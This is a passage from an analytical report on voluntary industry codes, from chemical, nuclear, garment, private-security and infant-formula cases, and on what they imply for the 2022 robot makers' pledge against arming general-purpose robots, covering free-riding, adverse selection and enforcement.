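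It remains odd that members stayed in a scheme that also protected non-members. *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation* (Lenox, 2006) tested two explanations on ten years of data from the chemical industry. Companies might take part to get benefits reserved for participants, or to sustain an institution that benefits the whole industry. The evidence supported the second explanation, and companies outside the program even gained more from it financially than those inside.

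Andrew King told a 2001 workshop (Environmental Law Institute, *Beyond Compliance*, 2001) that about 1,500 firms made chemicals in the United States. Only 130 took part in Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they owned roughly a third of the industry's facilities. Lenox (2003) argued in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* that the program would probably have collapsed without leaders such as Dow and DuPont, which stayed because they captured more of the benefit than others did. In the example, a firm that gained 5 from each pledge instead of 1 would make its own pledge at a cost of 4, whatever the others did.

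Boston Dynamics is the obvious candidate for that role among robot makers. Its Spot is probably the best-known walking robot, so the company has the most to lose when another company's robot carries a gun. This gives the 2022 letter a better chance of lasting than the ten-firm example suggests, but it also makes the letter depend heavily on one company and its owner.

### When a pledge pays for itself

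The free-riding argument assumes that a company gets nothing from its pledge that its rivals don't also get, but many managers would disagree. Fombrun, Gardberg and Barnett (2000) argued that good conduct earns a company a reputation of its own, which helps it attract resources and gives it an advantage over competitors. If a company gains more than 3 in this way, it will pledge even without a penalty or help from the others.

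Customers are one source of such gains, because a hospital or warehouse operator may prefer a robot from a maker that has publicly refused to arm it. Staff are another source, and they may matter more for AI companies because the best engineers can easily find work elsewhere. Google's 2018 principles grew out of staff protests, so the company had a private reason to make the promise even if no other company followed.

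A promise can also open markets. King, Lenox and Terlaak, in *The Strategic Use of Decentralized Institutions*, studied which facilities obtained ISO 14001, an international certificate for environmental management. They explain certification as a way to reassure trading partners who know little about a company or fear that it will take advantage of them. A buyer abroad who can't inspect a factory can ask for its certificate.

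All these gains depend on outsiders being able to tell which companies keep their promises. ISO 14001 requires an approved outside auditor to certify a facility, but nobody audits compliance with the robot makers' letter. In the chemical industry, members of the industry's program assessed themselves in the 1990s, and investors gave them no more protection than non-members. This suggests that most of the private gain from a weapons pledge goes to companies that have some other way of being believed, such as a public refusal that cost them money. Anthropic now has that credibility, although it paid heavily for it.

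The private gains from a pledge can also shrink. Google dropped its weapons clause in February 2025 even though some of its employees still criticized military work. A company that wants to sell to armies has a reason not to pledge at all, because a pledge could limit its access to that market.

### Ghost Robotics and the companies that never signed

Ghost Robotics, a Philadelphia company, makes a rugged four-legged robot called the Vision 60 and sells it mainly to armed forces. In October 2021, a year before the robot makers' letter, a Vision 60 appeared at an army trade show in Washington with another firm's remotely operated rifle on its back. The pictures spread widely, and *Robots cuadrúpedos resistentes portando armas automáticas* (Alvy, 2021), a post on a Spanish technology blog, rated the sight 11 out of 10 for how disturbing it was. Jiren Parikh, then the company's chief executive,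 defended the armed robot in an interview with IEEE Spectrum, saying that Ghost sold only to the United States and allied governments and would not dictate how they used the robots.

A free rider wants the public to trust robots but leaves other companies to earn that trust. Ghost, which did not sign the 2022 letter, doesn't quite fit that description. Its main customers are armies, which don't stop buying because the public finds a robot frightening, so it gains little from other companies' restraint. If each pledge were worth only 0.1 to Ghost, it would get 1 − 4 = −3 even if all ten firms pledged, so neither patience nor the threat of retaliation would persuade it to pledge.

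Ghost is therefore a weak link that the signatories can't fix among themselves. Its armed robot damages the reputation of similar-looking machines like Spot, but Ghost bears little of that damage. Its choice also paid off commercially when the South Korean arms maker LIG Nex1 bought 60 percent of the company in 2024 for about $240 million.

Parikh's position is that if a democratic government may lawfully arm a soldier, a supplier has no special standing to veto the equipment. This is coherent, and many people would share it. The signatories didn't answer it in their letter. They wrote that armed robots "widely available to the public" would be dangerous, and Ghost could reply that it doesn't sell to the public.

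### Maven after Google

When a signatory refuses a contract, the customer can look for another supplier. The best-known case is Project Maven. Google announced in June 2018 that it would not renew its contract to analyze drone footage, but it kept working until the contract expired in March 2019, which gave the Pentagon about nine months to make other arrangements. Palantir, a data-analysis company that has never objected to military work, became the main supplier. In May 2024 the Pentagon gave it a contract worth up to $480 million for the Maven Smart System, and a year later it raised the ceiling to about $1.3 billion.

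Maven has also grown beyond labeling objects in video and now helps commanders choose targets. For a time, it used Claude to do so. Google's withdrawal did not stop the program, though it may have slowed it down. The Pentagon has not published an estimate of any delay.

Free-riding is more tempting than the ten-firm example suggests, because the example treats the contracts that signatories refuse as if they vanished. In practice, some of them go to firms that didn't pledge, so the last holdout can earn more as more companies sign. Nine firms that pledge give up contracts worth 36 between them. If the holdout picks up a quarter of that, it gets 18 instead of 9. A pledge then survives repeated dealings only if the discount factor is at least two thirds, and at 0.9, cheating is profitable if a breach stays hidden for more than three periods. If the holdout picks up all 36, it gets 45, and cheating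 is profitable if a breach stays hidden for more than one period.

Even when a rival takes the work, a company that honors its pledge keeps its own engineers and products out of the weapon, which is all that some employees ask. Its refusal may also hinder the customer, especially if the company is much better than the next one. And it forces the customer to ask someone else, sometimes in public, as happened in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

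Refusal can also make things worse, because a supplier that would have insisted on safeguards may be replaced by one that won't. Companies that take military work often defend it on these grounds, and they have a point when the replacement is certain. But any company can make this argument, and if all of them accept it, there will always be a replacement. Whether a refusal matters depends on how many other capable suppliers would take the work.

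Walking robots have plenty of suppliers. The techniques are no secret, since the American military paid for much of the early research. *How US military funding propelled China's robot dogs* (Martina, 2026) reports that Unitree based its most successful models on work financed by an Army laboratory and other military programs. Unitree launched its Go2 model in 2023 at $1,600. Although Unitree signed the 2022 letter, Chinese state television has shown a different Unitree robot, armed, accompanying troops on an exercise. Governments can also build their own robots. *NCSIST showcases 3 military-specific robot dog models* (Focus Taiwan, 2026) reports that Taiwan's main military research institute unveiled three robot dogs in June 2026 for surveillance, reconnaissance and combat support.

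## Who signs, and whether signing changes conduct

Many companies can now build a walking robot, so a buyer, a job applicant or a city council may want to know which of them would refuse to arm one. A list of companies that have signed a pledge helps only if companies that would refuse are more likely to sign than companies that wouldn't. Even then, a signatory that behaves well might have behaved just as well without signing.

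### When a signature carries information

A scheme with weak checks tends to attract the members least likely to honor it. Economists call this adverse selection, a term from insurance, where a policy that costs everyone the same appeals most to people who expect to claim.

Suppose there are a hundred robot makers, of which sixty would never arm a robot and forty would if a good contract came along. Signing a pledge earns any of them goodwill from customers and staff. If nobody checks compliance, signing has no downside, whatever a company plans to do, so all hundred sign. A buyer who picks a signatory at random has a 60 percent chance of finding a company that would refuse to arm its robots, the same as before anyone signed. Most signatories are sincere, but the signatures don't help the buyer identify them.

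If an inspector catches half of all breaches and the penalty for each is 10, a company planning a breach gains 2 by signing and expects to lose 5, so it doesn't sign. The sixty sincere companies still sign, and a buyer can trust the list. With a penalty of 10, catching slightly more than one breach in five is enough to deter the other forty. If the inspector catches half, any penalty above 4 is enough.

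But if a cheating company loses only its 2 in goodwill when the inspector catches it, it still keeps 1 on average, so it is better off than if it had never signed. Expulsion therefore deters cheating only if it leaves a company worse off than one that never joined, which may happen if newspapers report the expulsion.

Inspectors also sometimes accuse honest companies falsely. If one honest signatory in ten loses 10 to a false accusation, honest companies still gain 1 on average from signing. If inspectors falsely accuse more than one in five, honest companies don't sign either.

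In this example an unchecked list is useless but harmless, because every company gains the same from signing. The list becomes misleading if companies with something to hide gain more. If joining costs 1.5 in fees and paperwork, and the goodwill is worth 1 to a company that customers already trust and 4 to one that they don't, only the distrusted company joins, so a buyer should be wary of signatories. Lenox compares membership in such a scheme to insurance. Members may take less care once they are covered, which economists call moral hazard.

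### Who joined the industry codes

Nobody has the data on weapons work needed to test these ideas. But American factories must report their toxic emissions to the government, so researchers have tested the ideas on environmental codes, above all Responsible Care. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 chemical firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each plant's emissions with those expected from a plant of the same size and industry.

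The firms that belonged to the program in 1990 were larger than nonmembers, did more of their business in chemicals and had better-known names, which King and Lenox measured by asking business students in New York which companies and brands they recognized. These firms had the most at stake in the industry's reputation. But members also polluted more than similar firms and worked in dirtier branches of the industry. Lenox later described the membership as a mix of leaders, such as Dow and DuPont, and laggards that wanted the program's protection without the effort. A laggard sued after a spill could point out that it followed the same practices as everyone else.

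It is less clear that the code attracted poor performers. The industry's trade association made Responsible Care a condition of membership in 1989, so many of its 1990 members had probably joined before then, for lobbying and other services. Dirtier firms may have had more need of lobbying. King and Lenox also looked at firms that joined or left between 1991 and 1996, and did not find that dirty firms rushed to join or that clean firms rushed to leave. Responsible Care is therefore better evidence that a weak code fails to keep poor performers out than that it attracts them.

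In 2003, Lenox and Jennifer Nash compared four trade-association programs, using a sample of more than 4,000 American firms in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. According to Lenox, more polluting firms tended to join at least one of the programs, while cleaner firms were more likely to join another. Only the programs that avoided this adverse selection had a history of expelling members that broke the rules.

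Four programs are too few to show that expulsion made the difference, especially since the industries differed in other ways, and Lenox presents expulsion only as a likely explanation. Still, the threat of expulsion was real in at least one code of the period. Nash reports in *Industry Codes of Practice* that the association of chemical distributors ended nine memberships because the companies refused an on-site audit. Responsible Care's trade association says it has never expelled anyone, although some firms reportedly resigned under pressure to do better.

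Customers can sometimes check compliance as an inspector would. About a third of the members of the American textile industry's trade association joined its voluntary environmental program. Nash found that these tended to be suppliers of clothing companies such as Gap and Levi's, which had their own codes. A mill that expects questions from Levi's has a reason to join only if it can answer them.

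Ski resorts are a simpler case because their code had no checks. The National Ski Areas Association launched its Sustainable Slopes program in 2000, and 177 resorts signed its charter. *Is Greener Whiter?* (Rivera and De Leon, 2004) studied western resorts' participation. The researchers noted that the program lacked outside oversight, specific standards and penalties, according to High Country News' *Ski areas green image not backed by action*. Participating resorts were more likely than others to score poorly on an environmental scorecard. The researchers concluded that participants hoped to look greener without doing the work.

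The scores came from the 2001 and 2002 report cards of the Ski Area Citizens Coalition, an environmental group. The resorts objected that these left out much of what they do, according to SAM Magazine's *Academics areas differ on Sustainable Slopes* (2004), and the researchers answered that they had found no other outside source. The objection has some force, because a campaign group chooses what to count. But the same group graded participants and non-participants, so its choices explain the gap only if they counted against participants. That could happen if, for example, large resorts were more likely both to join and to lose marks. The scores also date from the program's first two years, so they are better evidence of who joined than of what joining did.

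### Separating the code from its members

Toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half across the industry during the period King and Lenox studied, so a member of Responsible Care could truthfully advertise large cuts. But members cut their emissions no faster than non-members, and in one model they did so more slowly. That gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each firm with itself before and after it joined or left, partly because few firms had switched.

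One member of the association's board described the code's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The code asked for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying how much, and King and Lenox point out that a company could have met this requirement by using less paper in its offices. Members reported their own progress each year, with their chief executive's signature.

Members' plants differed from other plants to begin with, so a difference in their outcomes may not be due to membership. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, two economists who reexamined Responsible Care a decade later, used instrumental variables to address this. An instrumental variable is something that makes a firm more likely to join but can affect the outcome only through joining. Researchers compare firms that have it with firms that don't, whether or not they joined, and attribute the difference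 in outcomes to the difference in membership rates.

Suppose 80 percent of the firms with the push join a code, compared with 20 percent of the firms without it, and the firms with the push emit 103 tons on average while the others emit 100. The 60-point difference in membership goes with a 3-ton difference in emissions, so joining adds 3 ÷ 0.6 = 5 tons. The researchers never compare joiners with non-joiners directly, so the firms' own reasons for joining can't distort the result. The estimate is valid only if the push has no other effect on emissions.

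Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, applied this method to 3,278 plants and 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001. They used two sets of factors that influenced whether a firm joined. The first was the characteristics of the firm's other plants. If local pressure in New Jersey makes Dow more likely to join, Dow's plant in Louisiana also becomes a member's plant, although nobody in Louisiana has pressed it to clean up. The second was how many plants in the firm's branch of industry took part and whether the firm had belonged to the trade association before the code existed.

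They found joining raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent on average. Plants in the sample were cutting their pollution by about 4 percent a year, so the increase offset roughly four years of cuts. Joining also raised pollution relative to a plant's size by 15.1 percent.

The evidence that membership increased pollution is weaker than the evidence that it didn't reduce it. An earlier version of the paper, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, used a smaller sample of 2,735 plants and found a small average effect that was not statistically significant, with a likely range from a 2 percent cut to a 12 percent rise. In that version, an ordinary regression showed members' plants polluting about 20 percent more for their size than nonmembers' plants, but with instrumental variables the gap fell to between 3 and 5 percent. Most of the gap came from differences in which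 plants' owners joined.

The instruments could also be flawed. A firm that learns to cut emissions in New Jersey might use the same method in Louisiana, which would make the code look better than it is. A firm that belonged to the association before 1989 might own older plants, which would make it look worse. The authors tested for such problems and found no sign of them, but they acknowledge that no test can prove an instrument valid. They did not find in any version of their work that membership reduced the average plant's pollution, and neither did King and Lenox in any of their models.

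### Why accidents fell and pollution did not

The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, got a very different result for accidents in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, which covers 2,963 plants and 1,867 firms over the same years. They counted 304 accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in the hospital. Members' plants had a higher accident rate, 1.59 per 100 plants a year against 1.12 at other plants, so a simple comparison would suggest that the code was useless or harmful.

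Their instrument this time was the mix of chemicals a firm emitted. American law requires plants to install strict controls for a list of hazardous air pollutants. A firm that emits mostly these pollutants must cut them whether or not it joins, so the code's promise to pollute less costs it little extra, and good publicity gives it a reason to join. Emission controls don't stop a worker from falling or a tank from overheating, so the mix of chemicals should affect accidents only through membership.

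With this instrument, they estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 member plants a year, a reduction of 69.3 percent. They estimated savings of at least $180 million a year.

The size of the reduction is doubtful. The estimate is significant only at the 10 percent level, a looser standard than most researchers use. It also implies that members would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 plants a year without the code, almost four times the rate at non-members' plants. That is a large gap, though members' plants may well have been more dangerous. When the economists instead compared members' plants with non-members' plants that seemed equally likely to join, the reduction was 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. The code probably prevented some accidents, but perhaps far fewer than the headline estimate implies.

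They argue that the contrast with pollution arises because an accident hurts the company that has it, through lawsuits and higher insurance costs. Managers can also prevent many accidents cheaply by paying attention, with help from workers who don't want to get hurt. To pollute less, a company often has to buy equipment or redesign a process, and companies got little in return for cutting the many emissions that the law didn't limit.

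Visibility is a weaker explanation than it first appears, because every plant's emissions were also in a public government database, though an explosion gets on the evening news without anyone looking it up. Self-interest alone doesn't explain why a code would help, because a company that stands to lose so much from an accident shouldn't need a code to prevent one. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran answer that senior managers neglect safety even when neglect is bad for business. They cite BP's Texas City refinery, where a fatal explosion in 2005 followed cost-cutting and underinvestment by managers. Responsible Care required chief executives to sign a safety report every year and face their peers at regional meetings, which may have kept their attention on safety.

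The estimated reduction in fatal accidents was small and not statistically significant, although the theory predicts that the code would reduce them most because they are the most visible and most expensive kind. That may only be because the sample had about a hundred of them. The pollution and accident studies also used different instruments, so part of the contrast between their results could come from the method.

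Interviews with members are consistent with the self-interest theory. Nash describes a study of 16 mid-sized companies in the program. Some only wrote down what they already did, while others reorganized their environmental work. But all 16 had started checking the safety practices of the companies that transported their chemicals, and a few had dropped distributors that fell short. An accident on the road would have hurt the manufacturer too, and the distributor bore much of the cost of improving.

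For robots, which case applies depends on what the company sells and to whom. If a warehouse robot appears in the news with a rifle on it, the robot's maker is in much the same position as a chemical company after an explosion, so a pledge may help by making its managers pay attention. A maker that sells an armed model to an army is more like a company with an unregulated smokestack. Restraint costs it money, and its customer won't punish it for going ahead, so a pledge will probably change very little unless someone outside the company enforces it.

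### What outside auditors changed

Responsible Care did eventually require members to obtain third-party certification, starting in 2005. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King says his research with Lenox helped the program improve. If weak checks had caused the earlier failure, results should have improved after certification began.

Two studies looked for the improvement by comparing changes at members' plants after 2005 with changes at other plants. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 plants and 566 firms from 1996 to 2010 and found no statistically significant effect on accidents. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, studied emissions at 821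 plants over the same years and found no discernible effect on average.

The accident result doesn't necessarily count against the auditors, since the code may already have prevented the accidents that companies had good reason to prevent. The pollution result is harder to excuse. Earlier studies had found no reduction in pollution from membership, so effective audits should have had plenty to correct.

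The most likely reason is what the auditors checked. Nash describes an earlier, voluntary form of verification in which reviewers confirmed that a company had, for instance, a documented plan for chemical spills during transport, but did not assess whether the plan worked. If the later certification was similar, a plant could pass it without reducing its emissions. In the signing example, the inspector deters dishonest companies by catching breaches of the promise itself, which an inspector who checked only paperwork could miss. An auditor of the robot makers' letter would therefore have to check what the companies shipped, and to whom, as well as their written policies on weapons.

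### The six signatories of 2022

No one audits compliance with the robot makers' letter, so, as in the example, we would expect any company that valued the goodwill to sign it. Whether a signature meant anything therefore depends on what the company had to give up. None of the six signatories was publicly traded when it signed, and public information shows only roughly how much of each one's income came from armies.

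| Signatory | Military money before the letter | Owners in October 2022 | Since then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston Dynamics (United States) | The Pentagon paid for much of its early work on walking robots | Hyundai (80 percent) and SoftBank | Forbids weapons in its terms of sale; helped draft a state bill |
| Agility Robotics (United States) | A Pentagon research grant supported a forerunner of its humanoid robot | Founders and investors, including Amazon | Sells humanoid robots for warehouse work |
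| ANYbotics (Switzerland) | Little, if any, publicly known | Founders and investors | Sells inspection robots to industry; kept the letter on its website |
| Clearpath Robotics (Canada) | Canadian and American defence departments were clients | Founders and investors | Rockwell Automation, an American industrial company, bought it in 2023 |
| Open Robotics (United States) | The Pentagon's research agency paid for some of its simulation software | A nonprofit foundation | Alphabet, Google's parent, bought its commercial arm in December 2022 |
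| Unitree Robotics (China) | No direct sales publicly known; drew on research that the American military had paid for | Founder and investors | Armed robots of its make have appeared with Chinese troops |

Agility and ANYbotics had the least to give up by signing. Agility makes humanoid robots that move boxes, and ANYbotics makes four-legged robots that inspect industrial plants. They were probably sincere, but signing probably didn't change their conduct, since neither had a weapons business to leave or an obvious plan to start one. If the market for armed robots keeps growing, the pledge could later lose them sales, which would make their signatures more meaningful.

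Of the letter's six signatories, Open Robotics had the least power to keep robots from being weaponized. It doesn't make robots and is best known for the Robot Operating System, free software that anyone, including an army or an arms manufacturer, may download and adapt. Its engineers can decline to help with a weapon, which is a real commitment, but under the license it cannot control what others build.

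Clearpath gave up the most, at least on paper. Its 2014 promise allowed it to make armed robots that a soldier fires by remote control, but it ruled those out by signing the 2022 letter. It could still sell unarmed machines to armies, and it isn't publicly known whether it turned down any orders for armed ones.

By 2022, Boston Dynamics had mostly stopped relying on Pentagon money. The Marine Corps had shelved its pack-carrying robot in 2015, partly because it was too noisy, and the company had since turned to factories, construction sites and police bomb squads. Signing the pledge therefore cost it little current income, and it has a reason to keep the promise as long as civilian customers provide most of its revenue.

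Of the six signatories, Unitree best fits the description of a company seeking cover. It was a young Chinese firm that sold cheap robots abroad, often to people who knew little about it, so appearing beside Boston Dynamics was probably worth more to Unitree than to any other signatory. Unitree may have signed in good faith, but this is still adverse selection, because the company with the least control over where its robots end up had the most to gain by signing.

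The letter did keep out companies already known for armed robots. Ghost Robotics, whose robot had been photographed with a rifle a year earlier, could hardly have signed without reporters publishing the photograph again. Reporters can check a pledge against weapons that a company shows in public, but not against secret contracts or offers that the company has yet to receive.

A company's signature is also a poor guide to its conduct after it is sold. The letter does not require a buyer to keep a signatory's promise, and the buyer may have different customers and a different view of military work. Rockwell Automation had not signed the letter when it bought Clearpath. Google's own ban on weapons work was still in force when Alphabet bought the commercial arm of Open Robotics, but Google dropped it a little over two years later.

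## What separated enforced codes from symbolic ones

Google needed nobody's permission to drop its weapons clause in 2025. No outsider was responsible for checking whether it complied, and none could penalize it for dropping the clause. Some industries have enforced codes, which have independent checks on compliance and penalties that are actually imposed for breaches. Companies can join and break a symbolic code without consequence.

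A complete enforcement system has six parts. Someone tests companies before admitting them, inspects them afterwards, publishes the results and penalizes those that break the rules. An outside power, such as a court, an insurer or a regulator, makes the penalty hard to ignore. The members also need a way to revise the rules when their industry changes.

Andrew King gave a similar list in the Tuck School of Business article, with penalties at the top. He noted that antitrust law makes it hard for trade associations to impose penalties. Effective codes therefore tend to rely on outsiders to enforce them.

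### Four codes

After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, the companies that ran America's other reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects its own members' plants. In its *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission wrote that INPO had 27 members at the time and that the industry had given it "ample authority to bring pressure for change" on individual members.

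In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed more than 1,100 garment workers. Three weeks later, two international union federations and a group of clothing brands signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, a contract that the unions could enforce against the brands. Covington (2018), the law firm that represented the unions, reported that about 200 brands from more than 20 countries had joined and that they bought from over 1,600 Bangladeshi suppliers. Those suppliers employed 2.5 million people, according to IndustriALL's *Bangladesh Accord arbitration cases*.

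The International Code of Conduct for Private Security Service Providers is the closest of the four to a weapons pledge, because many of the companies it covers employ armed guards. Fifty-eight companies signed it in Geneva in November 2010, promising to respect human rights and to set up a body to verify that they did. Devon Chaffee of Human Rights First welcomed the code that day but warned that its value would "depend on how it's enforced", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *58 Firms Sign Historic International Code of Conduct*. The verifying body, the International Code of Conduct Association (ICoCA), followed in 2013. Companies, governments and human rights groups each hold a third of the seats on its board.

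The oldest of the four is the World Health Organization's code on marketing breast-milk substitutes, which governments adopted in 1981 to stop companies from promoting infant formula at the expense of breastfeeding. The code is a recommendation that each government can choose whether to make law, and a company that ignores it breaks no law in countries that haven't.

### Getting in

INPO has little need for an entry test because every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States is a member. Careless operators can't stay out, so membership doesn't depend on who chooses to sign.

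The Accord did not test a brand's record either, but it gave unions the right to take signatories to arbitration. Signing was risky for a brand that planned to ignore unsafe factories, so a signature was stronger evidence of commitment than one on an open letter.

At first, the security companies' code worked much like an open letter. A company only had to sign, and 708 had done so by September 2013. Today, according to ICoCA, a company that wants to be certified must first pass an outside audit against one of three management standards for security firms. A company that isn't ready can become a transitional member if its written policies pass a review and it promises to earn certification by a deadline. ICoCA gave NEC Security Services, a Ugandan firm, until the end of 2026 (ICoCA, 2024). Companies can also join as affiliates, which have no vote and no certification deadline.

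By October 2020 the association had only 94 companies, 29 of them certified, according to ICoCA's *2019-2020 Annual Report* (2020). The test probably doesn't explain all of the drop from 708, since demand for guards fell as the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan wound down and some firms closed or merged. But far fewer companies were willing to let someone check their compliance than to sign a statement about human rights.

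Membership has since recovered to 189 companies, more than half of them certified, according to ICoCA's *Q1 2026 Board Meeting Minutes* (2026). But the board heard that some affiliates never move up because they lack the capacity to pass the outside audit, so the audit can exclude small, honest firms as well as dishonest ones.

### Inspection

INPO sends teams to each plant about every two years. Some of the inspectors are on loan from other operators, and they watch how people run the reactor. The plant then gets a numerical grade based on the team's report. Devanney, a blogger and harsh critic of the federal regulator, thinks INPO works because its inspectors have run plants themselves and know where the problems are.

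The Accord's engineers looked for fire, electrical and structural hazards and returned to check the repairs. By 2021 they had made more than 38,000 inspections.

ICoCA relies much more on documents. Members fill in a self-assessment every year, and the staff review it and ask for evidence. Certificates last three years. The one that ICoCA (2025) issued to SGA Security, an East African firm, confirms that the company's "systems and policies" meet the code. It does not establish how the guards behave, a limit it shares with the audits in the chemical industry's Responsible Care program. The association's 2025 budget was about 1.9 million Swiss francs, or less than 11,000 francs per company, and its members worked in 106 countries and sea areas.

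ICoCA carried out its first of what it calls field-based reviews in December 2024, eleven years after the association began, though its staff had made field trips before. ICoCA's *2024-2025 Annual Report* (2025) describes the review, which followed allegations by United Nations human rights experts of abuses at Barrick's North Mara gold mine in Tanzania, where a certified company held the security contract. The reviewers interviewed guards, managers, police and local people and found no credible evidence against the company. They did not investigate the Tanzanian police, who also guard the area, because the association has no authority over them. The finding may well be right, but it addresses only part of what the UN experts had alleged.

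Subcontracting is another gap because a certified company may pass work to a smaller, uncertified firm. In April 2026, the association's staff listed closer oversight of subcontracting among their priorities.

The formula code has no inspectors of its own, so other organizations check compliance, including ATNI, a nonprofit that rates food companies on nutrition. ATNI's *BMS Index 2024* (2024) covered 18 formula makers and found that none fully followed the code. FrieslandCampina scored highest at 37 percent, Danone and Nestlé scored between 20 and 33 percent, and Abbott and Reckitt scored below 10 percent. Online marketing accounted for 61 percent of the breaches.

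### Publication

INPO holds plants to account without publishing their grades, and Ellis, who once ran the institute, lists confidentiality among the reasons it can. Operators speak more freely to inspectors if their mistakes won't appear in the press, and the people whose opinion matters most, including the chief executives of the other operators, hear the grades anyway. The grades also affect what a plant pays for insurance. The regulator can draw on INPO's work too. GAO (1991), a review by Congress's audit office, examined how the regulator used INPO's evaluations alongside its own inspections.

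Secrecy weakens enforcement that relies on outsiders to punish violators. The association of American chemical distributors, which ended nine memberships over refused on-site audits, had already ended three in 1995 because companies would not submit their environmental policies for checking. Nash reports that it never named any of them. Customers therefore couldn't tell an expelled distributor from one that had never joined.

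The Accord published the condition of individual factories but disclosed less about brands, and shoppers still don't know which two brands the unions took to arbitration. The arbitrators ordered that the brands' names stay secret while basic facts about the cases became public, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (2018).

ICoCA lists its members and their status on its website and reports the number of complaints each year, but it says little about individual cases. It has promised to publish more about its monitoring and complaints.

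### Penalties

INPO's best-known intervention came after the regulator shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania in 1987 because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president condemned the owner's management in a letter to its board, and the company's two top executives left in 1988. The case shows that INPO could help remove the head of a large company, but years of private criticism had not fixed the plant before the regulator closed it.

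The Accord penalized both factories and brands. A factory that refused to make repairs lost the business of all the signatory brands at once, and nearly 200 had been cut off by 2021. The unions could take a brand to arbitration, and did so twice in 2016, arguing that the brands had not made their factories fix hazards in time or made sure that the factories could afford the repairs. Both brands settled before the hearing planned for March 2018. According to IndustriALL, one of them paid $2 million toward repairs at more than 150 factories and another $300,000 into a fund for workers. That is at most about $13,000 a factory for repairs, which is small for a global brand, but the brand would have owed nothing under a voluntary pledge.

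ICoCA ended 12 memberships in the year to October 2020, 11 of them held by companies that had failed to submit their annual self-assessment. In 2025 it received nine complaints, had seven open concerns about compliance and expelled no members. Up to October 2020 it had received 24 complaints in total. Only five were about members, and it classed none as alleging a breach of the code. Since the industry supplies armed guards in war zones, the lack of such complaints probably means that people harmed by guards seldom know the association exists or have a safe way to reach it.

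ICoCA punishes companies for not reporting, but there is little sign that it punishes them for their conduct, so its code is partly enforced. It is still better enforced than the formula code, under which a company risks at most a poor score and bad publicity unless a national law applies.

### The power behind the penalty

INPO could do little to a member that defied it, but insurers and the regulator could do more. Under the Price-Anderson Act, the federal law on nuclear liability, every reactor owner must help pay for a serious accident at any other owner's plant. Devanney argues that this made the operators one another's insurers, and that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. The regulator can also close a plant. An operator that ignores a bad INPO grade therefore risks higher premiums and a shutdown.

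The unions' power over the brands came from the courts. A brand that lost an arbitration and refused to pay would have faced a judge in its home country. This arrangement also avoided the antitrust problem, since the brands were not punishing one another.

For security companies, the outside pressure comes from customers. In 2020 two members complained that customers gave them no credit for belonging to ICoCA when awarding contracts. Six years later the association's staff attributed most of its growth to contract requirements, particularly in Iraq and Somalia, and estimated that customers drive about 90 percent of demand for certification. Swiss embassies require it in some contracts, and so do TotalEnergies and its partners for the oil pipeline they are building in Uganda and Tanzania. A guard company that lost its certificate could no longer bid for this work. Nash saw something similar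 among chemical distributors and suggested that codes may work best when large, well-known companies enforce them on their trading partners.

Only national law can enforce the formula code, and that law is patchy. In 2020, 136 of 194 countries had some legal measure, according to UNICEF's *Marketing of breast-milk substitutes* (2020), though most of the laws left gaps. By March 2024 the number had reached 146, and these countries accounted for 91 percent of the world's births, according to Dairy Business MEA's *WHO report highlights gaps in implementation of Breast-Milk Substitute marketing regulations* (2024). ATNI's scores don't show whether companies behave better where the law is strict, because ATNI did not check companies against local law, according to its *BMS Index Executive Summary 2024* (2024).

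### Changing the rules

The original Accord ran for five years, so the parties had to negotiate again. The new version, which took effect in May 2018, named The Hague as the seat of any arbitration and the Permanent Court of Arbitration as its administrator, settling a question that had delayed earlier cases. INPO holds its members to standards they help write. Governments have added to the formula code through a series of World Health Assembly resolutions, so outdated text doesn't explain its weakness.

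ICoCA amended its code in 2021 and is considering another revision to deal with surveillance technology, drones and artificial intelligence. Graduate students in Geneva who studied the question for the association recommended extending the code to technology companies that test weapons in conflict areas, which would bring some of the firms in this report close to being covered. But change may be slow. The board could not formally adopt any resolution at its April 2026 meeting because too few industry directors attended.

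### Setting or design

Perhaps reactor operators would have behaved well under almost any code. There were few of them, and an accident at one plant could have closed the others. In the NRC's account, the industry recognized that any one utility's actions affect all the rest. Operators also faced a federal regulator with its own inspectors. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), from the industry's trade group, NEI, credits the regulator, INPO and the operators' own safety culture together, and the effects of the three are hard to separate.

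After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a White House commission considered an institute like INPO for offshore drilling. The commission's co-chairman, Bill Reilly, said that any such body would come on top of strong federal regulation, according to Claims Journal (2010). Wolak and Taylor praise INPO's monitoring but argue that two decades of restructuring in the electricity business have created new conflicts between public safety and a company's finances.

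Judging by the other codes, an industry's setting probably doesn't fully explain whether its code is enforced. The formula makers are also fairly few, the public has often condemned them as a group, and they operate under health ministries all over the world, yet their code is widely ignored. The chemical companies in Responsible Care shared a threat and had a regulator, but they faced no penalty for breaking the code, and joining did not reduce their pollution.

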